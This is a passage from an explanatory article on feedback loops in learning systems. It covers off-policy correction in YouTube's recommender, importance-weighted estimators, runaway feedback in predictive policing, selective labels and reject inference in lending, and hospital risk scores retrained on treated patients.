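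Retraining on fresh data would eventually fix the problem in this example, because every item keeps some chance of selection. If each new policy collected the next log, item 10 would become the most likely choice in the seventh round. But a system that always showed its single top choice would settle on item 5 or 6 after the first round and never log anything else.

### Weighting each recommendation

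The correction multiplies each logged recommendation's influence on training by a ratio. The update to the model is the sum, over the logged recommendations, of

(π / β) × R × ∇ log π,

where π is the probability of the recommendation under the policy in training, β is its probability under the logging policy, and R is the reward. The last term is the change in the model's parameters that would make the recommendation more likely. The ratio π/β is the importance weight already used for the support tickets. In the ten-item example, item 1 appears in the log ten times as often as item 10, but for the same π each appearance of item 10 counts ten times as much. With this correction the policy converged on item 10.

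The weight covers only the current recommendation, although the reward also depends on what the system shows over the next few hours. A full correction would also multiply in the ratios for those later recommendations. That would make the weights vary enormously, so Chen and colleagues accepted a small bias. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method by multiplying ratios over several steps.

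YouTube's team could not record β directly because many of the recommenders were outside its control, and some always made the same choice in the same situation. To estimate β, the team trained a second output of its neural network to predict which video the whole mixture of recommenders would show, given the user's history and context. This output learned from every video in the log, while the main output learned only from videos that had earned a reward. If one recommender always picks video X for a certain kind of user and another always picks Y, the prediction approximates how often such users see each.

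This works if the model's summary of the user includes whatever the other recommenders based their choices on. If the summary leaves any of that out, the estimated β is an average over users whom those recommenders treated differently. The analyst made the same mistake with the support tickets after the company deleted the record of how difficult each ticket was.

### Several videos at a time

YouTube shows a whole page of videos, and a policy that is ideal for choosing one may be poor at choosing sixteen. Chen and colleagues assumed that a user responds to at most one video on the page and that its value does not depend on the others. If the system draws K videos independently and removes duplicates, the chance that a given video appears is 1 − (1 − π)^K. Training on this chance instead of π multiplies each weight by

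K × (1 − π)^(K − 1).

With K = 16, a video whose π is 1% gets a multiplier of about 13.8, so its probability rises quickly. At 20% the multiplier is about 0.56, and at 50% it is close to zero. Once a good video is nearly certain to be on the page, the system stops raising its probability, which leaves room for other videos.

In a second simulation, one item earned a reward of 10, another earned 9 and the other eight earned 1 each. The ordinary correction put almost all the probability on the best item. The version for two items also gave the second-best a large share, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) estimates the split from the published chart at roughly 60 to 40.

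### Results on live users

Chen and colleagues tested each change on YouTube itself. Their main measure was the time people spent watching.

| Change | Watching time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training with exploratory data | +0.07% | not given |
| Weighting by π/β | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjusting for 16 videos at a time | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Loosening the limit on large weights | −0.52% | not given |

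These effects cannot be added together, because each improvement became part of the system against which the team tested the next one.

The exploratory data came from 5% of users. Completely random recommendations could have been inappropriate, so the system sampled from videos that the model already rated highly. A comparison model trained on the same amount of data without exploration, so the gain came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

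Weighting by π/β nearly tripled the share of the system's nominations that came from outside the previous model's top-ranked videos. The effect on users is less clear. Chen and colleagues interpret the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign of more enjoyment, but total watching time did not change significantly, and the next improvement in the table came with a fall in videos viewed.

The tests also involved a small share of users, so nearly all the training data still came from the old system. They show what happens when a corrected model learns from an uncorrected model's log, but not what happens after it has trained on its own results for months. The weights also do not remove credit for videos that people would have found anyway. That credit may be a large part of the total if YouTube resembles Amazon.

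### Why limiting the weights can help

The last row of the table concerns the cap on weights. YouTube's production system treated any weight above about 20 as 20, and raising this limit to about 148 made recommendations worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that, without a tight cap, the policy could overfit to a few logged videos that happened to earn a high reward. A cap limits how much credit a lucky outcome can receive, but it also introduces bias.

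Suppose a site shows video A to a random 98% of visitors and video B to the other 2%, and half of those who see B watch it. An analyst uses the log to estimate what share of visitors would watch if everyone saw B, so the right answer is 50%. The analyst weights each visitor who saw B by 1/0.02 = 50. The table compares the estimate using this weight with the estimate when the weight is capped at 25. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random scatter.

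| | Average estimate | Typical error, 100 visitors | Typical error, 10,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight of 50 | 50% | 50 points | 5 points |
| Weight capped at 25 | 25% | 35 points | 25 points |

With 100 visitors, about two see B and one watches it, and each additional viewer would raise the uncapped estimate by 50 points. The cap halves both the average estimate and its scatter, and when the scatter is this large, reducing it outweighs the added bias. With 10,000 visitors, most of the scatter is gone, but the bias is as large as before. YouTube's logs are vast but spread over millions of videos, so many individual videos are closer to the 100-visitor case.

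### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

Two refinements reduce the scatter at less cost. Write w for a case's weight and y for its outcome. The ordinary estimate divides the sum of w × y by the number of cases. The self-normalised estimate divides it by the sum of the weights instead:

(sum of w × y) / (sum of w).

In the example, this is the share of B's viewers who watched it, so it no longer matters whether slightly more or fewer visitors than expected saw B. With 10,000 visitors, the typical error falls from 5 points to about 3.5. The estimate is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the data grow.

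Self-normalising also helps when a system searches for the policy with the highest estimate. If outcomes are never negative, the system can raise the ordinary estimate by favouring whatever actions are in the log, because this increases the total weight. Dividing by the total weight removes that advantage. But at YouTube, self-normalising brought no further improvement once the cap was in place.

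The doubly robust estimate adds an outcome model, which predicts the result of each action from what is known about the situation. It is the average, over all cases, of

m + w × (y − q),

where m is the predicted outcome under the target policy and q is the predicted outcome of the action in the log. The second part uses the logged outcomes to correct the model's errors. If the model predicts that 45% of people would watch B, the correction averages five points and brings the estimate back to 50%. The typical error with 10,000 visitors is then about 3.6 points.

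This estimator is consistent (it approaches the truth as the data grow) if either the propensities or the outcome model is right. If the model correctly predicted 50%, its errors would average out to zero under any weights. If the propensities are right, the correction offsets a bad model's errors. When both are slightly wrong, the errors partly cancel. If the analyst believes that 4% of visitors saw B, twice the true share, the ordinary weighted estimate falls to 25%, but the doubly robust one is 47.5%, because the mistake halves only the five-point correction.

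### Videos that never reach the ranker

All of these formulas still require overlap. In a two-stage system, the ranker can only choose from the candidate generator's shortlist, so overlap can fail before the ranker makes any choice. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) proves that choosing a generator by its own score, without considering what the ranker could do with its shortlist, can be arbitrarily bad. In a small constructed example, this approach achieved a value of 0.21, while methods that judged both stages together achieved 0.85.

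Chapagain proposes subtracting a penalty from each policy's doubly robust estimate. The penalty is proportional to the policy's average squared weight, which is 50 for always showing video B. Chapagain tested this on real MovieLens ratings, but with constructed logging probabilities, because the data do not record what people were shown. The methods that maximized only the estimated value selected policies scoring about 0.89 or 0.90, but about 65% of those policies' choices were ones the logging policy could not have made.

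The usual warning signs did not reveal this problem. Effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision, was higher for these policies than for the one chosen with the penalty. Choices that the logging policy never made produce no large weights because they do not appear in the log. YouTube's estimated β has a related weakness, since that type of output gives every video a positive probability, even one that a filter has excluded.

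With the penalty, the method chose a policy with an estimated value of 0.83 and almost no unsupported choices. Nobody knows which policy would have done best. In simulations where the true answer was known, the penalised method did slightly worse on average than the best alternative (0.715 against 0.722). The method is therefore more useful for deciding which estimates to trust than for finding the best policy.

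### Rules that the log leaves out

Even when a video or product is shown, the learning system may not have access to the rule that selected its audience. At Amazon, teams across the company supply blocks of recommended content and decide which customers are eligible for each. Zhao, Goodman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mitigating Targeting Bias in Content Recommendation with Causal Bandits* that the central ranking system cannot track all these rules. It credits a block with the purchases and other valuable actions that follow within a set period, such as 100 minutes, after the block has been on a customer's screen for more than a second. A block aimed at signed-in customers therefore looks effective, because those customers spend more anyway.

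Zhao and colleagues trained one model to predict what customers would do without seeing the recommendations. They subtracted its prediction from what customers did and trained the ranker on the difference. Of the six blocks they examined, one aimed only at high-value customers had the highest average reward, 7.70, compared with 6.14 for a block open to everyone. The high-value block's estimated contribution was smaller, 0.15 compared with 0.24.

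Zhao and colleagues' first model could learn from customers for whom Amazon had randomly hidden the recommendations, or from customers who had not scrolled far enough to see them. Using the second group avoids hiding recommendations, but these customers differ from others. Some may already know what they want to buy, and predictions based on this group were 5–10% higher. In a live test, the version based on the second group improved Amazon's overall measure of customer experience by 0.13%, and the randomised version improved it by 0.05%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the harm from hiding content, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the test does not show that the non-randomised version was better. All seven estimates across five experiments were positive, and four were significant at the 5% level.

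### Hidden intent

A user's intentions are harder to recover than a company's rules. YouTube will show more wedding videos to someone who is planning a wedding, and that person will also watch more of them, but the log may not contain the reason. *PUID* (Li, 2026) explains why the doubly robust estimator does not solve this. The estimator's two parts rely on the same incomplete record, so the estimate can be biased even if both parts fit that record perfectly.

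Li instead limits how far the true weight for each user and item can be from the estimated one, and trains the recommender for the worst case within those limits. Earlier methods used a single limit. Li makes it tighter where the recorded features predict well whether the user will see the item, and reports better results than existing methods on three real datasets. The limits depend on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the log. They are also tightest where exposure is most predictable, which is often where overlap is weakest.

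If the system chooses partly at random, better logging is a more direct solution. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose saving one item that the system could have shown but did not, along with how likely the system was to choose it relative to the item shown. If the unshown item was a third as likely, the system had a 75% chance of picking the shown item from the two. The random choice between the two items does not depend on the user's hidden intent, though intent influenced which two items were candidates.

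This also takes less computation than recording full propensities. Athey and colleagues note that companies often don't record those because calculating them for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation, and many systems sample an item without working out its exact probability. Their method estimates the effect of a content feature, such as a friendly tone, as the system delivers it. If friendly answers also tend to be shorter, the estimate includes the effect of their length.

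### Random videos in a real feed

A platform can also insert random items and compare the reactions. KuaiRand, a public dataset from a short-video platform, records how users reacted when the system occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these insertions with ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 33.6% of a video's length when the system recommended it normally and 13.3% when it was a random insertion.

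Some of this gap is expected, since a recommender is supposed to match videos with people who will like them. But the gap makes a video's ordinary average weak evidence of how a different audience would respond. The ranking of content categories was more reliable than the averages. Its correlation with the ranking from random insertions was 0.78, and the two rankings shared seven of their top ten categories.

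As a simple correction, Zhang and colleagues subtracted each user's usual watching rate and reset the overall average to match the one from random insertions. This removed 80% of the error in the category averages but only 21% of the error in the differences between categories. A separate correction for each category, learned from about a week of random insertions, reduced the average error in the following week from 18.5 percentage points to 2.5, while a single correction for all categories reduced it only to 5.3.

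In simulations where every propensity was known exactly, weak overlap left the weighted data with only as much information as an equally weighted sample 5.3% of their size, and the correct weights produced more than twice the error of the simple user adjustment. Giving each user five times as many videos halved the error of the weighted estimate.

### Choosing what to log

Random insertions are expensive if people watch so little of them. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out how to choose the logging policy so that the later estimate is as precise as possible. If the designer knows nothing about the target policy or the likely rewards, choosing uniformly at random gives the best protection against the worst case. If both are known, the best probability for each action is proportional to

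(its probability under the target policy) × √(its chance of success).

Suppose one video succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the target policy shows the first to 10% of users and the second to 90%. The best logging policy for estimating the target policy's value shows the first video to 25% of users. It gives a more precise estimate than running the target policy itself, and more users see the better video.

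In a simulation with 10,000 possible actions, Douglas and colleagues evaluated a target policy that chose among the ten best. A log of 1,000 cases concentrated on the ten actions with the highest predicted rewards gave as accurate an estimate as a log of 100,000 cases with actions chosen uniformly. However, a designer who knew the rewards exactly would not need the log, and with rough predictions the formula can do worse than running the target policy itself. Douglas and colleagues therefore recommend pulling uncertain predictions towards the average. A log restricted to ten actions also cannot be used to evaluate any other action.

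### Testing whether a model feeds on itself

All these methods require engineers to know which actions to weight or randomise. In a large company, one model's output often becomes another's input, and nobody may know every route by which a model's predictions feed back into it. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a search engine that predicts whether a result is news. The model has learned that news gets many clicks. If the search engine features a result because the model rates it as news, the result gets more clicks, and the model then rates it as even more likely to be news.

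Today's and tomorrow's predictions can be strongly correlated without this loop, because the result may be news on both days. Wager and colleagues therefore add a small random number to each prediction before the rest of the system uses it. They then check whether tomorrow's predictions, before any new noise, depend on today's noise. Since the noise is unrelated to anything else, it can affect tomorrow's prediction only through a feedback loop. If adding 0.1 today raises tomorrow's prediction by 0.02 on average, the feedback strength is 0.2.

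The standard error of this estimate is approximately

s / (σ × √n),

where s is the standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions, σ is that of the added noise, and n is the number of predictions. If s is 1, σ is 0.1 and n is 10,000, the standard error is 0.1, so the test would probably miss a feedback strength of 0.1. But today's prediction usually explains much of tomorrow's. If accounting for it reduces the unexplained variation from 1 to 0.3, the standard error falls to 0.03 and the same feedback is easy to detect. A more general version fits a curve, which matters when feedback starts suddenly, for example once a score is high enough for the search engine to feature the result.

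Wager and colleagues tried the method on data from a classifier that a search engine was already using and was about to connect more closely to other models. They simulated the feedback rather than measuring it in the live system. They used half of about 100,000 historical records to fit the model, and added feedback and noise to the other half over five periods. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the simulated rules did not fit its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction.

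Engineers could run the same test on a recommender by adding noise to its scores for videos and checking those scores the next day. They would not need to know whether the feedback came through clicks, a popularity list or another model. But the test measures only how a prediction affects the next prediction for the same video. It would miss a loop that takes months to change people's tastes, or one in which promoting one video lowers the score of another.

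## Police patrols and loans, where outcomes are seen only after the system acts

Police departments and lenders, like video sites, learn mainly from cases they chose themselves. A video site can show someone a random video and learn from the reaction with little risk, but random patrols and loans are much riskier. A patrol discovers crime only in the district it visits, and a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A district may therefore have no discoveries in the log because no patrol went there, and a rejected applicant might have repaid.

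### Two districts and an urn

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur from past records. Police patrol the places with the highest forecasts, and whatever they find goes into the records for the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study a simple version with one officer, two districts and an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The model makes the favourable assumption that the officer finds crime at its true rate in both districts.

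If the two crime rates are equal, the share of patrols settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1 even for rates of 10% and 11%.

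The reason is easier to see with many patrols and a short memory. Suppose a department sends out 1,000 patrols a month, and a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. The department starts with an even split, then divides each month's patrols in proportion to the previous month's discoveries. Leaving chance aside, this is what happens:

| Month | Patrols to A | Patrols to B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
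|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |

The split in month 2 is correct, since B has 52.4% of the crime and gets 52.4% of the patrols. But the 58 crimes found in B that month reflect its extra patrols as well as its higher crime rate, so the next update counts the same difference twice. Every month multiplies the ratio of patrols by another 1.1.

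The department might not notice anything wrong, because total discoveries rise from 105 to 109 a month. If its only aim were to find as many crimes as possible, and the rates never changed, sending everyone to B would be the best policy. Ensign and colleagues instead assume that the department aims to give each district a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

Their proof also doesn't establish how fast the shares change. The basic urn keeps every ball for ever, so each new ball changes the shares less. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, with one visit a day and the same rates of 10% and 11%, B's share would take nearly 800 years to reach two-thirds, ignoring chance. Real systems give more weight to recent crimes. Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day and used data from two districts of Oakland, California, whose crime rates were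 further apart. Almost all patrols went to one district within 1,000 days.

### Discounting a discovery by the chance of the visit

Let p be the share of patrols that go to A, and let a and b be the two crime rates. An average patrol adds p × a discoveries to A's record and (1 − p) × b to B's. Ensign and colleagues correct this by throwing some discoveries away. They keep a discovery in A with probability 1 − p and a discovery in B with probability p, so the records grow by

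- A: p × a × (1 − p)
- B: (1 − p) × b × p.

Both expressions contain the factor p × (1 − p), so the ratio of new records is a to b however the department divides its patrols. In month 2 of the example, the department would keep about 24.9 of A's discoveries and 27.4 of B's. The ratio is again 1.1, and month 3 would have the same split as month 2.

Importance weighting, which divides each discovery by the probability of the visit, has the same effect on average as discarding and uses all the data. But a department can discard discoveries without altering its software. Ensign and colleagues tested discarding on the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the first companies to sell predictive policing. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times. The split between two districts varied widely from run to run without discarding, but fluctuated around the correct value with it.

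The correction needs overlap. If A gets no patrols, p × (1 − p) is zero and the records stop growing. PredPol's software divided a city into square boxes 500 feet on a side and selected those with the highest predicted risk, rather than choosing at random. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a city where the software picked the top 24 boxes in each police district for every shift. It would never send a patrol to the box ranked 25th, and nobody recorded the probability that officers would go there for other reasons.

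### Crimes that the public reports

Victims and witnesses report many crimes regardless of where the patrols are. If these reports match the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, which is close to the correct 52.4% and far from 100%. For the two Oakland districts, the formula gives about 60% to the one with more crime, where 56.7% would be correct. Reports therefore prevent the complete runaway but leave some error. To remove that error, Ensign and colleagues discard only discoveries and adjust the weight on reports from the district the officer did not visit.

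People in some districts may report less of the crime they experience. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which districts with low reporting rates got fewer predicted hotspots regardless of how much crime they had. Filtering the officers' own discoveries cannot correct this, because it does not supply the reports that people never made.

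### Drug crime in Oakland

A researcher needs another measure of crime to find out how far police records are from actual crime. Kristian Lum and William Isaac chose drug offences in *To predict and serve?* (2016) because a national health survey also measures drug use. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population modelled on Oakland's residents to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest.

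Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to PredPol's algorithm and counted how often it would have flagged each location during 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all three groups.

That result does not depend on a feedback loop, since the records were already unrepresentative. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its real size.

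Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. The Oakland district with the most recorded drug crime had 609 incidents and a randomly chosen district had seven, a ratio of 87 to one. Estimated actual drug crime in the two districts was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day.

According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, MacDonald of PredPol replied that the company did not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answers in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the study chose drug crime because health surveys offer a comparison, and that records of other crimes can also be unrepresentative. Lum also responds to the objection that people do not always take drugs at home, noting that about 65% of the incidents involved possession and that the feedback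 result does not depend on where drug users live.

Simpler methods have the same weakness. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary maps of past crime. Patrols became more concentrated under both. PredPol had the smallest average gap between patrols in black and white neighbourhoods in five of eight scenarios, and in some cases white neighbourhoods got the larger share of patrols. The researchers conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster and might become worse over a longer period, although on one measure bias grew fastest under a map based on the latest month of crime.

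### Evidence from real patrols

All of these results come from theory or simulation. The urn result is a theorem about a simplified model, and no officer in Oakland or Baltimore followed the simulated forecasts. The Markup (2021) also notes that Lum and Isaac's study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, analyses real patrols from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded the company PredPol. Each day officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol, drawn by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The map was chosen at random, and officers did not know who had made it.

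The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when it did not. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but recorded crime there also doubled or nearly doubled. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the algorithm's boxes in the third (8.5% against 14.9%). The algorithm used burglaries and vehicle crimes, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or discretionary offences instead.

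Unlike the Oakland simulation, the trial compared an algorithm with human analysts, who may have had biases of their own, so equal proportions do not show that either was fair. The trial also could not detect a slow feedback loop, because the two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions, and any change that one kind caused in the crime records would have affected both.

Jabri's study comes closer to measuring the loop. In November 2019, PredPol added home and commercial burglary to the crimes used in one large city's forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. The software kept calculating the old boxes but did not send them out. Jabri could then compare boxes that officers had been told to patrol with boxes chosen in the same way but never shown to them, adjusting for each location's crime history.

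Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30%. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, roughly doubling, and there was weaker evidence of a rise in traffic incidents. Gunshot calls were one of the inputs to the forecast, so patrols added to the evidence for sending more patrols. But they prevented several serious crimes for each gunshot call they added, and most of those crimes would probably have been inputs too. On balance, the forecast in this city may have directed patrols away from places they had just visited. A forecast that used traffic offences could have sent them back to those places.

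The list of boxes also changed often. Of the 1,924 boxes that the original forecast flagged at least once in about nine months, 83% were on the list for 30 or fewer day shifts. The software did not keep choosing the same few boxes, although it may have kept returning to the same neighbourhoods. Jabri did find a racial disparity, since arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in and around the boxes but arrests of black people did not. The city kept no record of where patrol cars went, so these results measure the effect of telling officers to go to a box, whether or not they went.

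### Loans that nobody granted

A lender learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it approves the application. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this difficulty, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. It uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if a judge releases that person. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the core problem in judging a new decision system, because the data come from the system that the new one is supposed to improve.

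Suppose 1,000 people with irregular incomes apply for a loan. Loan officers approve 100 of them after hearing about their savings, which nobody enters in the database, and 90 repay. A model trained on these loans predicts a 90% repayment rate for people with irregular incomes. If only half of the other 900 would have repaid, the true rate for all 1,000 applicants is 54%. A lender that trusted the model and approved everyone would expect 100 defaults and get 460.

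Savings are a hidden confounder here, but De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for selected samples often fail even when there are no hidden confounders. For example, if the officers had refused everybody with an irregular income, the data would contain no repayment outcomes for those applicants, and the corrections would lack the overlap they need.

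A lending model's mistakes also last for different lengths of time. If it approves too many people, the defaults soon appear in the next training data. But the log doesn't record whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so retraining on the lender's own results won't correct mistaken rejections. Unlike the share of patrols in the urn, this error need not grow.

Differences in leniency between judges can help analysts evaluate a model when outcomes are known only for released defendants. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the people released by the most lenient judge. If that judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%, the model removes the people it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's released group until 80% of that judge's defendants remain. The analyst then compares how many people in each released group missed their hearings. This works if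 the judges receive similar cases, but it can't show how the people jailed by the most lenient judge would have behaved if released.

### Filling in the missing repayments

Lenders call the attempt to guess these missing outcomes reject inference. Most studies test it on accepted applicants, the same unrepresentative group that caused the problem. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) has a better test, using 1,967 applications that Monedo, a lender offering small loans in Spain, had approved at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the usual way.

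Monedo normally approved 20–40% of applicants. If the two groups are comparable, about 73–84% of the people it rejected would have fallen behind, so the old model was useful, but it also turned away the 16–27% who would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to check several ways of estimating how a new model would perform. The table gives the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans among those the model would approve.

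| Method of evaluation | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 3.6 percentage points |
| Accepted applicants, weighted to resemble all applicants | 3.2 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 11.7 |
| Simulated outcomes for rejected applicants | 1.3 |

The doubly robust method did badly partly because the lender sees no result when it rejects someone, so the researchers had to adapt the formula. Predicting the missing results was also hard with 2,409 facts about each applicant. The last method, which Kozodoi and colleagues developed, treats each rejected applicant's old risk score as the probability of a bad loan. It uses that probability to assign the applicant a good or bad outcome at random, then evaluates the new model on accepted and rejected applicants together. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The method depends on the old scores, but in simulations it beat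 evaluation on accepted applicants alone, even when the scores contained large errors.

Reject inference helped less with training, where only four of the nine corrections tested ranked above making no correction. A model trained without the rejected applicants would have had 23.9% bad loans among those it approved. Treating every rejected applicant as bad raised this to 31.4%, and weighting the accepted ones lowered it slightly, to 23.5%. The paper's own method gave the best result, 22.1%. It sets aside the rejected applicants who are most and least like accepted ones, uses a simple model to label the remaining applicants whose outcomes it predicts most confidently, and trains a stronger model on the enlarged data.

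Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training would add about $3 of profit per loan and better evaluation about $29. Evaluation would add more because a lender that knows its true risk can choose a better approval rate. Both estimates assume terms typical of small US loans. The comparison covers only one lender, and the researchers developed two of the winning methods themselves. But without the random loans, Monedo could not have told which corrections worked.

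### The price of lending at random

The profit formula in the same study gives a rough price for such a sample. It assumes a loan of $375, 17.33% interest, and a loss of half the amount owed on every bad loan. A borrower who repays returns about $440 and one who does not returns $220, so with 66% bad loans the average result is

0.34 × $440 + 0.66 × $220 − $375 = −$80.

On these terms, 1,967 random loans would lose about $158,000. If the sample improved the choice of approval rate as much as the simulated outcomes did, the lender would gain $29 a loan and make up the loss after about 5,400 further loans. These figures depend heavily on how much the lender recovers from bad loans. If it lost only a fifth of the amount owed on them, the random loans would make a small profit.

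Approving loans at random can harm borrowers as well as the lender. About 1,300 of Monedo's randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind, and many of them had debts that the usual model would have prevented. The lender might also recover its losses by charging other customers more. But some of the roughly 670 who kept up their payments would normally have been refused. If a lender never experiments, it refuses people like them without anyone knowing how many there are.

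To learn about applicants it would normally reject, a lender could keep its usual rule but approve a random 2% of them, counting each one 50 times in later estimates. It could also exclude the riskiest applicants from these random approvals, though it would then learn nothing about them. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits exploration to a range of applicants in this way, and considers offering them a smaller loan first. A default then costs less, but the lender also learns less, because someone who repays a small loan might still default on a large one.

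*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) proposes choosing job applicants partly for how much the decision-maker would learn from them, and suggests that the idea could also apply to credit scoring. Its survey of industry reports found no firm that hired this way. A lender using such a rule would make fewer loans to applicants whose outcomes it can already predict, but it would still need to know each applicant's probability of approval to weight the results later.

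Experiments are much cheaper after the loan has been made. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection with a million borrowers per run, choosing 8% of actions at random lowered the collector's score by only about 0.5%, or roughly $1.50 per decision. The collector decides how to pursue existing debt, so a poor choice puts no new loan at risk.

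## Hospital risk scores retrained on patients they helped to treat

The outcomes in a hospital's records reflect treatment as well as illness, because doctors give the most care to the patients who worry them most. The records still look more complete than a lender's, since a hospital usually knows whether each patient lived or died, while a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

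A well-known example is a 1990s attempt to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the models produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that when the researchers asked doctors about this rule, the doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early and get help sooner. Hospitals then admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care, and this works so well that fewer of them die.

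The rule was accurate for patients who got that care, but using it to decide who needed care was dangerous because the model had attributed the effect of the treatment to asthma. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% without it, and that 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. The records would show a death rate of 5% for asthmatics and 10% for other patients. A hospital that used those rates to send its lowest-risk patients home would start with the asthmatics, and their risk of death would rise to 25%.

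Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method. The networks had learned from the same kind of records and could have picked up the same pattern, but they had no readable rules in which the researchers could have spotted it.

Engineers train the first version of a hospital risk score on records of patients whom doctors treated without it. Once a hospital uses the score, the score also influences who gets treated, and engineers may train the next version on the resulting records.

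### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two feedback loops that push a retrained model in opposite directions. In one, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, so clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The log now contains a high-risk prediction followed by no event, which looks like a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate when treatment is more effective.

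Suppose 40% of a group of patients would deteriorate without treatment, treatment halves this risk, and the hospital treats anyone with a score above 30%. While the group is treated, 20% deteriorate. A model retrained on only the latest records gives these patients a score of 20%, so the hospital stops treating them and 40% deteriorate. The next retraining raises the score to 40% again. Retraining on all past records would make the swings smaller, but the score would hover around the 30% threshold, and the patients would still go untreated about half the time.

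*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains the general problem. A score that prompts treatment adds a second causal path from a patient's characteristics to the outcome, and a new model learns the combined effect of both paths. When the new model replaces the old score, the treatment that the old score prompted stops, so the new predictions are wrong. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports on a study of how using a model can spoil the training data both for that model and for others. For example, a sepsis warning that prevents kidney failure would also change the records used to train a kidney model.

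The other loop begins with a poor prognosis. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate it with venovenous ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood of a patient whose lungs are failing. ECMO is scarce and often causes complications, so the imaginary hospital doesn't offer it to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. For the next five years, such patients don't get ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts 0% for them.

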